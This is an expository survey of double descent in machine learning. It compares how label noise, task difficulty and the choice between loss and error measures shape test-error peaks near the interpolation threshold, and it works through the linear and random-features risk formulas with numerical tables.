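On CIFAR-10, test error plateaus over a range of widths near the threshold, where extra channels bring almost no improvement, and then starts to fall again. This already departs from the idea that bigger is always better. Nakkiran and colleagues warn that peaks are smaller and easy to miss without added noise, but they still found clear ones.

On CIFAR-100, both ResNet18 and the plain network show a peak with the original labels. The plain network's curve is an average over five runs, so its peak is unlikely to be due to chance. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, so it has 500 images per class instead of 5,000. The network has fewer examples to learn each class from, and many classes resemble each other.

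The other clear case is translation. Transformers are networks that process a text by letting each word draw on information from the others. Nakkiran and colleagues trained six-layer Transformers to translate German into English, on about 160,000 sentences, and English into French, on 200,000. They varied the size of the vector that represents each word and scaled the rest of the network with it. The test loss peaked at an intermediate size. This is a peak in loss, not in classification error. A sentence usually has several good translations but the training data contain only one, so the choice of one correct word over another is a lot like noise for the network.

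### Mistakes already in the datasets

Without added noise, Gu and colleagues' networks with one hidden layer showed no peak on MNIST, only a bend in the curve at the threshold, but their plain convolutional network and ResNet18 did show a peak on CIFAR-10. They suggest that the difference arises because CIFAR-10 already contains more labelling errors than MNIST. Umar and colleagues saw a very small peak on uncorrupted MNIST and also attribute it to labelling errors. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* gives the same explanation for its peak on CIFAR-10 with no added noise.

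The explanation is plausible but cannot be complete. Nakkiran and colleagues trained on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, with the same label mistakes, and got a plateau. *Reproducing deep double descent* found no peak there either, so something in the training recipe must contribute. Gu and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, or about 78,000 steps, while Nakkiran and colleagues trained the plain network for 500,000 steps. The learning rates and the pooling steps inside the network also differed. The two groups may also have plotted different quantities. Gu and colleagues describe their curves sometimes as test error and sometimes as test loss, and a network that becomes overconfident near the threshold can have a peak in loss while its error barely changes.

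The sweep by Nakkiran and colleagues also puts a loose limit on the effect of the mistakes already in the original labels. If those mistakes acted like added noise, they would have to be equivalent to well below 5% noise, because adding 5% produces a peak and the original labels produce only a plateau. The comparison isn't exact, because a network can partly learn the pattern in human labelling mistakes, whereas uniform noise has no pattern.

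Arithmetic tasks avoid the problem of hidden label mistakes. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) uses modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face. Every correct answer is known exactly, so the only wrong labels are the ones the experimenters added. Test error still showed double descent as network width increased, across several noise ratios, activation functions and optimisers. Deliberate noise is therefore enough to produce the peak, even without hidden mistakes. Whether the peak requires some kind of noise is a harder question.

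### The same network on an easy and a hard task

Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024) give the most controlled comparison in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*. They trained networks with one hidden layer to tell two classes apart, using 1,000 training images shrunk to 8 × 8 grey pixels. They tried 22 widths from 1 to 5,000 units and repeated each run with four random seeds. They trained with squared loss and stopped once the network had fitted every label or the loss had stopped improving.

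For telling a handwritten 3 from a 5, training and test error both improved steadily with width. There was no peak at any size. When Jeffares and colleagues added 20% label noise and changed nothing else, the usual double descent appeared. (With two classes, the noise convention matters more than with ten. Replacing 20% of the labels with random ones makes only 10% of them wrong, while flipping 20% makes all of those wrong.)

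Jeffares and colleagues ran the same procedure on photographs of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, with no added noise, and found a peak. The architecture, number of images, image size and training settings were the same as for the digits, but the task was harder. They think the digits show no peak because that task is very simple.

This is good evidence that difficulty matters, but it doesn't show what kind of difficulty matters. An image of 64 grey pixels may not contain enough information to distinguish some cats from some dogs. Two nearly identical images can then have different correct labels. For a network given only the pixels, this is no different from label noise.

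### Does noise stand in for a mismatch?

Nakkiran and colleagues treat wrong labels as a proxy for model misspecification, a mismatch between the data and what the model can represent. They base this on a thought experiment in which a fixed rule, too complicated for the network to learn, produces the wrong labels. For example, a scrambling function could turn each image's pixel values into a number that determines whether the image gets a wrong class and which one.

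The argument is sound and shows that randomness is not needed, but it does not prove the general claim. The scrambled labels have the same effect as noise because they were built to resemble it, scattered over the images so that close neighbours disagree. Many mismatches lack this scatter. For example, a network too narrow to represent an unusual type of ship will be wrong about a whole group of similar images whose labels all agree. It isn't obvious that forcing the network to fit such a group would damage its other predictions as much as fitting scattered exceptions would. For linear models, theory shows that a mismatch produces a peak without any noise. For deep networks, Nakkiran and colleagues say only that they believe the intuition extends and that their experiments are consistent with it.

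In 2023, Gu and colleagues argued instead that the peak appears only when imperfect models learn from noisy data. They reasoned that a learner that fits complete and correct data has learned the true rule, so its test error should not rise as it approaches that fit. They also argued that a learner with ideal regularisation (constraints that keep a model from overfitting) would not show a peak even with noise. The first argument assumes a training set that covers every case, which no real dataset does. A network trained on a finite sample can fit all the correct labels and still be wrong on cases between the training examples.

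In a thesis a year later, Gu put more weight on the task, attributing double descent to the complexity of the relationship between model and task. Gu also speculated that the peak may not appear in straightforward tasks. This is close to the view of Nakkiran and colleagues and fits the contrast between digits and pets.

Peaks that appear without added label noise don't settle whether noise is essential to double descent, because the data may already contain noise. CIFAR-100 has some wrong labels, a sentence can have many correct translations, and tiny photographs lose information.

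In adversarial training, a program alters each training image slightly in the direction that most misleads the network, and the network must still classify it correctly. Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNet18s of different widths this way on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images without added label noise. They then measured robust error, the share of test images that the network gets wrong when a program alters those too. Robust error had a prominent peak, whereas ordinary training on the same dataset gives only a plateau in test error. The labels had the same rate of mistakes in both cases, but adversarial training made each one much harder to fit. The two experiments also differ in the number of images, the optimiser and the kind of error, so the harder fitting may not be the only cause of the peak. Still, this is the best evidence among these experiments that a harder fitting problem can produce a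 peak without more wrong labels.

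## Test loss and test accuracy compared

Researchers plot double descent in both test error and test loss, and often treat the two as interchangeable. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, defines double descent as a pattern in "generalization error (or loss)" and illustrates it with the test loss of ResNet18s on CIFAR-100. But test error only counts mistakes, while test loss also depends on how much probability the network gives to the right answer. With moderate label noise, the two usually get worse together near the threshold. The loss peak can still be much more prominent or occur at a different width, and it sometimes appears when the error barely changes.

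### What cross-entropy measures

The last layer of a classifier produces a score z for each class. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

f_c = e^(z_c) / Σ_j e^(z_j).

The network predicts the class with the highest probability. If it gives an image's label y a probability of f_y, the image's cross-entropy is −ln f_y, and the test loss is the average over all test images. Cross-entropy has no upper limit. It is 0 when f_y is 1, 0.69 nats when f_y is 0.5, and 6.9 nats when f_y is 0.001.

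Suppose two networks each misclassify 20% of the test images. On its mistakes, the first gives the true class a probability of 0.2, while the second gives it 0.001. The mistakes add 0.2 × 1.61 ≈ 0.32 nats to the first network's average cross-entropy loss and 0.2 × 6.91 ≈ 1.38 nats to the second's. If networks changed from the first kind to the second and back as width increased, the test loss would peak while the test error stayed flat.

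A low test loss limits the test error. On a misclassified image, another class has at least as much probability as the true one, so the true class has a probability of at most 0.5 and the loss is at least 0.69 nats. A network with an average loss of 0.2 nats can therefore misclassify at most 29% of the images. A high loss constrains the error much less, because a few images can cause it. If a network gives the true class a probability of 10⁻¹² on 1% of the images, those images alone add 0.28 nats to the average.

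The loss also depends on the overall size of the scores, which has no effect on the error. Doubling every score doesn't change which class scores highest, so no prediction changes. If the true class trails the winning class by a margin m, the loss on that image is at least m nats, so doubling the scores roughly doubles the loss from a serious mistake. Doubling also makes the network more certain of its correct answers, which lowers the loss on them. The average loss can therefore rise or fall, depending on how common and how serious the mistakes are.

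### Noisy test labels are not a rescaling

Corrupting the test labels only rescales the test error, but the loss has no such conversion. Let each test label change with probability p to one of the K − 1 wrong classes, chosen uniformly. The expected loss on an image with true class y is then

(1 − p)(−ln f_y) + (p/(K − 1)) Σ_{c≠y} (−ln f_c).

The first term is the clean loss multiplied by 1 − p. The second term depends on how the network divides the remaining probability among the wrong classes, which has no effect on the clean loss. Cheng and Spiegel derive the equivalent formula for their noise convention.

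Two networks that classify every image correctly show the difference. There are ten classes and p is 20%.

| Network | Probability of the true class | Probability of each other class | Loss on clean labels | Loss on noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.80 | 0.022 | 0.22 | 0.94 |
| Confident | 0.99 | 0.0011 | 0.01 | 1.37 |

The confident network has the lower loss on clean labels and the higher loss on noisy ones. Rescaling the loss could not reverse the order, so changing the test labels can change the shape of a loss curve. The cautious network's probabilities exactly match the frequencies of the noisy labels, so its expected loss on those labels, 0.94, is the lowest any network can have.

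A reader of a published loss curve therefore needs to know which test labels it uses. Ma uses clean ones. Cheng and Spiegel measure loss on noisy labels and error on clean ones, because their theory is about predicting labels that come from the same noisy source as the training labels. In their sweep with 20% of labels redrawn, even the best possible network has a loss of about 0.87 nats. A network that is right about every image and almost certain each time could score about 5 nats, because 18% of the test labels are wrong and each of them can cost up to 27.6. (The limit of 27.6 exists only because Cheng and Spiegel treat any probability below 10⁻¹² as 10⁻¹². At most 0.5% of predictions reached that limit at any width, which adds about 0.14 nats to the average.)

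The units of test loss also vary. Nakkiran and colleagues label the test loss of their translation networks "per-token perplexity". Perplexity usually means e raised to the power of the cross-entropy, and on that scale a rise of one nat in cross-entropy appears as a 2.7-fold increase.

### Why fitting wrong labels makes mistakes confident

Training keeps raising the score of an image's label after the network's answer matches it, because this still lowers the training loss. For the loss on one image to fall to 0.01 nats, the network has to give the label a probability of 0.99. If that label is wrong, the true class gets a probability of at most 0.01. A test image that the network treats the same way then has a loss of at least 4.6 nats, twice the loss from giving ten classes equal probability. A network too narrow to memorise the wrong labels can't give them such high probabilities, so each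 of its mistakes tends to add less to the test loss.

*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* reports that loss and accuracy behaved differently near the training images in plain convolutional networks trained without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. The experimenters removed some of the finest detail from copies of each training image, altering them slightly, and checked how well the networks reproduced the training labels on the copies. Accuracy rose steadily with width. The loss on the copies peaked near the threshold, at k = 15, and then fell, even though the loss on the unaltered images was close to zero from the threshold onwards. The peak was considerably higher around wrongly labelled images than around correctly labelled ones.

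A network at the threshold can fit a label on one image and assign that label very little probability on a nearly identical one. The experiment measured agreement with the training labels, including the wrong ones, so it doesn't directly measure mistakes on new images. It does show that loss can have a peak where accuracy has none, on the same networks and images.

Test loss can keep falling as networks get wider, even when nearly all the answers are correct and accuracy has almost no room to improve. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* compares accuracy and loss on clean test labels in networks with one hidden layer of 17 to 4,097 units, which learn arithmetic with 113 possible answers. Narrow networks often predict the true answer even for corrupted training examples, but they give it a probability that matches the share of correct labels. With 30% wrong labels, a probability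 of about 0.7 gives a loss of 0.36 nats on clean labels even if every answer is right. The paper argues that wider networks can separate the answers by larger margins under the same weight decay, which makes them more certain and reduces the loss.

The same paper treats low test loss as a sign of confidence, but low loss indicates confidence only when most of the answers are right. In Cheng and Spiegel's networks trained on random labels, the loss at the peak corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.00017 for the test label, compared with 0.1 for a uniform guess. Averaging the predictions of many sampled networks lowered the loss to that of a uniform guess.

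### Sweeps that report both measures

The most complete numbers for a width sweep come from a control experiment by Ma, who trained vision Transformers from scratch on 5,000 CIFAR-100 images with 20% label noise and tested them on clean labels. These networks process an image as a sequence of patches, and the width w is the length of the vector that represents each patch. The figures are averages over three runs.

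| Width w | Test loss (nats) | Test accuracy | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4.21 | 12.5% | 39.5% |
| 48 | 7.22 | 9.8% | 99.7% |
| 96 | 7.44 | 10.7% | 100% |
| 192 | 6.81 | 12.3% | 100% |
| 288 | 6.84 | 12.2% | 100% |
| 384 | 6.88 | 12.2% | 100% |

Test accuracy is lowest at w = 48, but test loss is highest at w = 96. The wider network classifies 0.9 percentage points more of the images correctly, but its loss on the images it gets wrong is large enough to outweigh this and make its average loss higher. Chance would move a single accuracy measurement on 10,000 images by about 0.3 points, so the accuracy difference is probably real.

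The networks at the two ends of the table are almost equally accurate. The widest network recovers 89% of the accuracy lost between w = 24 and the worst width, but reverses only 17% of the rise in loss. From w = 48 onwards, every network has a higher loss than one that gives each of the hundred classes the same probability (4.61 nats), yet is about ten times as accurate as guessing. All these networks classify badly because they were trained on only 50 images per class, so the table is better evidence about the shape of the curves than about well-trained networks.

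In other width sweeps, the peaks in test loss and test error are closer together, though the papers give fewer exact figures. In Cheng and Spiegel's plain convolutional networks with 20% of labels redrawn, test error and test loss both peak near the threshold. When all the labels are random, only the loss has a peak. Gu and colleagues report that accuracy mirrored the loss in their small networks on MNIST. Nakkiran and colleagues use test error for most of their image experiments, but also plot loss for plain networks with different amounts of weight decay.

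Ma's main experiments vary rank instead of width. They use LoRA, which freezes a pretrained network and trains only small added matrices. The rank of these matrices limits how much the network can change, so its role is similar to that of width. The table shows a low, a middle and a high rank for each network, and all the test labels are clean.

| Pretrained network | Added label noise | Ranks | Test loss (nats) | Test accuracy |
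|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny, images | 20% | 1, 64, 768 | 1.57, 2.10, 1.95 | 60.4%, 53.9%, 57.5% |
| DeiT-Tiny, images | none | 1, 64, 192 | 1.19, 1.50, 1.52 | 66.4%, 65.0%, 65.7% |
| Swin-Tiny, images | 20% | 1, 96, 768 | 1.35, 1.38, 1.60 | 65.8%, 68.3%, 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, news articles | 20% | 1, 64, 1,792 | 0.48, 0.54, 0.44 | 85.8%, 83.0%, 87.8% |

With noisy labels, DeiT-Tiny and Qwen2.5-7B both have a peak in test loss and a dip in test accuracy. DeiT-Tiny's accuracy is lowest at rank 32 (53.5%) and its loss peaks at rank 64, so the dip and the peak again occur at slightly different ranks. Without added noise, DeiT-Tiny's loss rises by 28% between ranks 1 and 192, while its accuracy changes by less than one percentage point.

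Swin-Tiny's test loss also rises without a matching fall in accuracy, this time with noisy labels. Its loss and accuracy are both higher at every rank above 1 than at rank 1. The model already fits 99.2% of the training labels at rank 1, so the sweep starts near the interpolation threshold and covers almost none of the U-shaped stage.

Overconfidence explains only a small part of the loss peak for DeiT-Tiny trained with noisy labels. Recalibrating the model's probabilities left 83% of the rise in loss. The model also made more mistakes, which lowered its accuracy by 6.5 points.

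*Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (2025) reports a clearer case of test loss peaking without a peak in classification error, in a physical network that learns without a conventional computer. The experimenters kept the network fixed and varied the number of training examples. They trained it with a hinge loss, which is zero for answers that are right by a sufficient margin and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. The test hinge loss peaked at 6.4 parameters per training example, while the classification error only rose as the examples became fewer. Because the network's width was fixed, the experiment doesn't show whether the same happens as width changes.

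### Squared error

Theoretical work on double descent usually uses squared error, the squared difference between a model's output and its target. For classification, the target is typically 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Belkin and colleagues showed in early network experiments that training with this loss also produces a peak in classification error. Nakkiran and colleagues found the same with random features on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. The peak moved with the number of training examples.

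*High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* reports simulations of a solvable non-linear network in which squared test error shows double descent without label noise, and noise amplifies it. The simulations don't vary the network's width.

The Brier score measures squared error and can also be used for a network trained with cross-entropy. It sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer over all classes, so it lies between 0 and 2. For DeiT-Tiny with noisy labels, Ma reports that the Brier score rises from 0.542 at rank 1 to 0.628 at rank 64. The test error rises from 39.6% to 46.1%. Both are increases of 16%, while the cross-entropy rises by 34%. In this case the Brier score, which is bounded, follows the test error much more closely than the unbounded cross-entropy.

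A linear model's outputs are unbounded, so its squared error can become very large. In a task with two classes, labelled −1 and +1, the sign of the output gives the predicted class. Suppose the correct output for an image of class +1 is 1, and fitting noisy labels adds a normally distributed deviation with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The expected squared error is then σ², and the model misclassifies the image when the deviation is below −1.

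| σ | Expected squared error | Chance of misclassifying the image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 16% |
| 3 | 9 | 37% |
| 10 | 100 | 46% |

From the first row to the last, the squared error grows 400-fold, while the chance of a mistake approaches its upper limit of 50%. So if a formula gives an infinite peak in squared error at the threshold, the classification error there is still no worse than guessing.

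## Linear models in which the peak can be calculated

The error curve for least-squares regression depends only on the variance of the label noise, the strength of the signal, and the ratio of features to training examples. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) derived the curve for very large datasets in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*. It rises to infinity at the interpolation threshold and falls again beyond it. The formulas are for squared error in a linear model, so they explain how noise can produce a peak but don't predict the test error of a deep network.

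### The model and its fitting rule

Each of the n training examples has d features, x₁ to x_d, and its label is a weighted sum of them plus noise:

y = β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d + ε.

The features are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. The noise ε has mean zero and variance s. The signal strength r is the sum of the squared coefficients, β₁² + … + β_d², which is also the variance of the labels without noise. The ratio g = d/n takes the place of width.

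Least squares minimizes the sum of squared training errors. With fewer features than examples, only one set of coefficients does this. With more features than examples, infinitely many sets fit every label exactly, and the usual choice, as with random Fourier features, is the minimum-norm solution, the set whose squared coefficients have the smallest sum.

Hastie and colleagues point out that gradient descent also ends at this solution if it starts with all coefficients at zero. Each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the coefficients, and only one solution that fits every label is a combination of those inputs.

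The risk is the average squared difference, on new inputs, between the model's prediction and the label without noise. (Measured against noisy test labels, the squared error is larger by s at every g.) When d and n are both large, the risk is

s·g/(1 − g) for g < 1,

r(1 − 1/g) + s/(g − 1) for g > 1.

### Where the noise term comes from

A short calculation gives the terms containing s. Let X be the table of training features, with one row per example and one column per feature.

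1. The fitted coefficients are a linear function of the labels. They are therefore the sum of two parts: the coefficients that the rule would give for noiseless labels, and those that it would give for the noise alone.
2. On a new input, the second part shifts the prediction. Because the features are independent with variance 1, the average square of this shift equals the sum of the squared noise coefficients.
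3. The table X acts separately along min(n, d) directions. Along each one, it multiplies a coefficient by a number called a singular value, a, to give a contribution to the training labels. To reproduce noise of size u in that direction, the fit needs a coefficient of u/a. Since u has variance s, the noise term is s times the sum of 1/a² over all the directions.
4. For d < n, that sum also equals the sum of 1/D² over the features, where D is the length of the part of a feature's column that the other columns cannot reproduce. The column has n entries and there are d − 1 other columns, which leaves n − d + 1 free dimensions, so D² is n − d + 1 on average. If the features are normally distributed, the average of 1/D² is 1/(n − d − 1), and the d features together give d/(n − d − 1). For large n and d this is g/(1 − g).
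5. For d > n, the same argument applies to the rows of X. It gives n/(d − n − 1), or 1/(g − 1) at large sizes.

Holzmüller (2020), in *On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression*, gives these exact formulas for normally distributed features and credits the one below the threshold to Breiman and Freedman (1983). The average noise term is finite when d ≤ n − 2 or d ≥ n + 2, and infinite at the three values in between.

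Test error peaks near the threshold because some singular values are almost zero there. With 1,000 examples, the smallest singular value is about 9 for 500 features, about 13 for 2,000 features, and typically around 0.03 for 1,000 features. Fitting one unit of noise in the direction of the smallest singular value takes a coefficient of about 0.1 with 500 or 2,000 features and about 30 with 1,000.

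A tiny singular value means that some combination of features hardly varies among the training examples, so using it to change the training predictions by even one unit takes a huge coefficient. But the combination varies as much as any other among new inputs, so the same coefficient causes very large errors on them.

The smallest case has one example and one feature. The fitted coefficient is β + ε/x, so if x is 0.01, noise of 0.1 shifts the coefficient by 10. With one example and 1,000 features, the fit can spread the same correction over all of them, and the noise term is only about s/1,000. Belkin and colleagues attributed the second descent to this shrinking of the coefficients.

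The term r(1 − 1/g) arises because the minimum-norm solution is a combination of the n training inputs, which span only n of the d dimensions. On average, a share n/d of the true coefficients' squared length lies within that span, and the fit misses the rest. As features are added, this term grows and the noise term shrinks.

### The curve in numbers

The table gives the risk for r = 1 and two noise variances.

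| Features per example (g) | Signal term | Noise term | Risk at s = 0.2 | Risk at s = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 × s | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 × s | 1.80 | 3.60 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 10 × s | 2.09 | 4.09 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 × s | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The noise term is proportional to s at every g, because its multiplier depends only on g. Doubling s adds 2 to the risk at g = 1.1 but only 0.2 at g = 2. This agrees with the network sweeps, where wrong labels raised test error more near the threshold than far beyond it.

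A model that ignores the data and always predicts zero has a risk of r, which is 1 here. With s = 0.2, the risk in the second descent reaches its minimum of 0.69 at about g = 1.8. It then rises back towards 1, because with very many features the minimum-norm solution captures almost none of the signal. Hastie and colleagues show that if the noise variance is at least as large as the signal strength, the fit never has a lower risk than the zero prediction beyond the threshold.

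In this model, the second descent never brings the risk below its lowest value before the threshold. The risk is close to zero when g is close to zero and rises from there, so there is no first descent. This is because the model is well specified, meaning that it includes every feature that affects the label, so even a small model has no bias for extra parameters to reduce. *The generalization error of random features regression* (Mei and Montanari, 2019) points out that the number of parameters here is tied to the dimension of the input. Increasing g therefore changes the problem as well as the model, whereas widening a network leaves the images the same.

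### Missing features

Hastie and colleagues also consider a model that leaves out some of the features that affect the label. Let κ be the share of the signal strength carried by the features it includes. If the omitted features are independent of the included ones, their contribution to the labels acts exactly like noise. The formulas still hold after three changes:

- The signal strength r becomes rκ.
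- The noise variance s becomes s + r(1 − κ).
- The risk gains a constant r(1 − κ), the part of the label that the model cannot predict.

The risk is therefore infinite at the threshold even when s = 0, as long as the model lacks some relevant feature. This linear result is behind Nakkiran and colleagues' suggestion that wrong labels are a proxy for a mismatch between model and data.

Unlike in the well-specified model, adding features now reduces the share of the signal that is missing. Hastie and colleagues let this share shrink as (1 + g)^(−a), so a larger a means faster improvement. With a = 2, r = 1 and s = 0.2, the formula gives a first valley of 0.92 at g = 0.21. The risk is 4.6 at both g = 0.9 and g = 1.1, and the second valley is 0.82 at about g = 2.8. This curve has all the stages of double descent, and its lowest point lies beyond the threshold.

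The risk in this example rises again when g becomes very large. In another of their models, every feature is a noisy measurement of a few hidden variables that determine the label. Extra features help average out the measurement noise, so the risk keeps falling as g grows. This model is probably the closer analogy to a wide network, whose channels all process the same image.

Xu, Shen and Zhao (2026) derived exact risks for a related case in *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models*. The true function is a combination of D waves, and the model uses a random selection of N of them to fit n noisy measurements. As D, N and n grow in proportion, the risk becomes infinite at N = n, with or without noise. The next table applies their formulas to the case where n is 80% of D and the total signal energy is 1.

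| Noise energy | Lowest risk with N < n | Risk with all D waves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.40 |

In the last row, the best choice below the threshold is to fit almost nothing. Xu and colleagues conclude that which side of the threshold has the lower minimum depends on the noise level and the sampling ratio. Their formulas in fact give a simple rule: the widest model has lower test error than the best model below the threshold when the noise energy is less than the signal energy, and higher test error when it is greater.

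### From flipped labels to noise variance

A wrong class label isn't a small random number added to the right answer, but in a two-class task it has an equivalent noise variance. Write the classes as +1 and −1, and flip each training label with probability p. The average label for an input of class c is then

(1 − p)c + p(−c) = (1 − 2p)c.

The label's square is always 1, so its variance is

1 − (1 − 2p)² = 4p(1 − p).

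Flipping labels adds noise and also shrinks the signal. The linear formulas apply if each input consists of d random values of +1 or −1 and the first value is the true class. The signal strength is then (1 − 2p)², where p is the share of flipped labels.

| Labels flipped (p) | Noise variance (s) | Average label for class +1 | Signal strength (r) | r/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.19 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 4.3 |
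| 10% | 0.36 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.8 |
| 15% | 0.51 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.56 |

Raising the share of flipped labels from 5% to 20% multiplies the noise variance by 3.4, slightly less than the fourfold rise in wrong labels. At g = 1.1, the noise term grows from 1.9 to 6.4. With ten classes and one output per class, the variance summed over the outputs is 1 − (1 − p)² − p²/9, which grows by a similar factor, from 0.10 at 5% to 0.36 at 20%.

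When more than about 15% of labels are flipped, the noise variance exceeds the signal strength, and the minimum-norm fit beyond the threshold always has a higher squared error than predicting zero. The fit can still have the right sign, and so pick the right class, more than half the time, whereas a prediction of zero doesn't choose a class.

The classification error can be calculated in the same example. Below the threshold, the prediction for an input of class +1 has mean 1 − 2p and variance s·g/(1 − g). Above the threshold, the mean shrinks to (1 − 2p)/g and the variance is r(1/g − 1/g²) + s/(g − 1). With many features, the predictions are approximately normally distributed, so the probability of a wrong sign can be calculated from the mean and variance. In the table, the risk is measured against the shrunken labels and the classification error against the true classes.

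| g | Risk, 5% flipped | Classification error, 5% flipped | Risk, 20% flipped | Classification error, 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 1.9% | 0.64 | 22.7% |
| 0.9 | 1.71 | 24.6% | 5.76 | 40.1% |
| 1.1 | 1.97 | 28.0% | 6.43 | 41.5% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 23.6% | 0.82 | 36.3% |

At g = 1.1, quadrupling the share of wrong labels more than triples the risk but raises the classification error only from 28.0% to 41.5%. The gap in classification error between g = 0.5 and g = 1.1 narrows from 26 points to 19. Proportionality to the noise variance therefore holds for squared error but not for classification error, even in the linear model.

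The linear model also can't explain why label noise shifts a deep network's peak to greater widths, because noise raises the linear model's peak but leaves the threshold at g = 1.

The other difference is that a deep network learns its features during training. Hastie and colleagues describe a setting in which the linear model is still a good approximation. If a network is so large that training barely changes its parameters, the change in its output is roughly a weighted sum of the parameter changes, so the network behaves like a linear model with one feature per parameter. They stress that this holds only for such "lazy" training, and that learning the features could change the results significantly.

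### A lower limit for almost any features

Real features are neither independent nor equally variable, so one might hope to remove the peak by designing better ones. Holzmüller proved that this is impossible for a very broad class of features, as long as the model uses the minimum-norm solution. The noise term is at least

s·d/(n + 1 − d) for d ≤ n,

s·n/(d + 1 − n) for d ≥ n.

The proof assumes little more than that the label noise has variance at least s at every input and that the feature vectors of the n examples almost always span as many dimensions as possible. The bound holds for any number of examples and features. With 1,000 examples, the noise term is at least 1,000s for 1,000 features, 9.9s for 1,100 and about s for 2,000. The formula for the large-size limit gives infinity, 10s and s for the same feature counts.

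For d ≥ n the bound follows from the fourth and fifth steps of the derivation above. After the features are rescaled to have equal variance, the squared distance between one example and the span of the others is d + 1 − n on average, for any distribution. Since the average of a reciprocal is at least the reciprocal of the average, each of the n examples contributes at least 1/(d + 1 − n), and undoing the rescaling can only increase the total. Holzmüller adapted the bound for d ≤ n from earlier work by Mourtada.

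The theorem covers random Fourier features, polynomial features and the outputs of deep networks with random weights, provided that the activation function (the non-linear function that each unit applies) is smooth in a certain sense. Sigmoid, tanh and GELU qualify. ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, doesn't qualify because there is a small probability that all the weights and inputs are positive, and the network then reduces to a linear map whose outputs span too few dimensions.

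Holzmüller also tried to approach the limit by training networks to produce 30 features that minimize the noise term, for either 15 or 60 examples. The results support the conjecture that features spread evenly over a sphere are the best possible, though even these have an infinite noise term at d = n.

The bound applies to least squares without a penalty on the coefficients, and to a neural network only if just the last layer is trained, starting from zero. It doesn't measure how well the model recovers the signal, so the model can still perform very well far beyond the threshold even if the noise term is high near it.

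Werner (2026), in *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data*, tested whether the second descent still occurs when the errors are much cruder than flipped labels. In simulations with 50 training examples, Werner added 100 to the labels of 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples, or to some of their features, and tested on clean data. With enough features, the minimum-norm fit did better than several methods designed to resist such outliers. Part of this advantage may come from shrinkage, since in the formula for independent features the predictions of a very wide fit approach zero, whatever the outliers.

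### Random features

A random-features model is a network with one layer of N hidden units whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. It generalises random Fourier features. Unlike plain linear regression, it can gain parameters while the inputs stay the same, because N can grow, so it is a better match for a width sweep.

Mei and Montanari calculated its test error for inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, when N, the number of examples n and the input dimension are all large and in fixed proportion. Suppose that the true function has a linear part of strength r and a non-linear part of variance q, and that the labels have noise variance s. The risk is then

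r·B + (s + q)·V + q,

where B and V depend on the proportions and the activation function, but not on the noise. So the contribution of label noise is again proportional to s at every width.

Without a penalty on the weights, both B and V are infinite at N = n. The peak therefore appears even with noiseless labels and a purely linear target. In plain linear regression with all relevant features included, a target without noise produces no such explosion. Beyond the threshold, B and V both fall steadily with N, and in the cases that Mei and Montanari plotted the largest widths gave the lowest error. (Here V measures the variation caused by label noise alone, and B collects everything else, so other ways of splitting the error by source give different curves.)

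The formula also makes precise the idea that a rule too complicated for the model acts like noise, because the non-linear part q enters next to s as if it were random. Mei and Montanari checked this in simulations with 300 examples in 100 dimensions. One target was linear with a noise variance of 0.5, and two had no noise but a non-linear part of variance 0.5. All three gave nearly the same test error at every width. The result holds because a random-features model of this size can learn only the linear part of the target. A deep network that learns its own features can fit much more.

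*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) measures classification error in such models. The main task has two classes, and the class depends on one input variable, while sixteen others are irrelevant. Nikolaou flipped 20% of the labels for half of the inputs and 10% for the rest, fitted between 16 and 4,096 random ReLU features to 512 examples by minimum-norm least squares, and repeated this for 40 training sets at each width.

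| Random features | Excess classification error |
|---|---|
| 64 | 3.4 points |
| 528 | 33 points |
| 4,096 | 9.9 points |

Excess error is the error on noisy test labels minus the error of the best possible classifier, which is 15% here. At the peak, the excess error was 33 points, which corresponds to misclassifying about 47% of inputs when the test labels are clean, barely better than random guessing. Most predictions there depended on the particular training set. A small penalty on the weights removed the peak.

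The widest model recovered most of the lost accuracy but was still less accurate than the model with 64 features. This differs from the curves of Mei and Montanari, probably because the rule in this task is so simple that a few dozen random features capture it. In terms of the linear model, little of the signal was missing at g = 0.125, so extra features could capture little more of it.

Nikolaou repeated the experiment on two real datasets with 20% of the training labels flipped. On 629 images of handwritten digits in ten classes, the test error peaked at 88%, close to random guessing. Networks with all layers trained have a much lower peak error, so random-feature models overstate the damage from wrong labels at the threshold.

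### A solvable network that learns its features

*High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* analyzes a network whose first layer is trained. Each hidden unit squares a weighted sum of the inputs, and the output is the average over the units, minus a constant. Multiplying out the squares gives a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs, so the network is a linear model on those products. However, training changes the weights inside the squares, so only some combinations of coefficients are possible.

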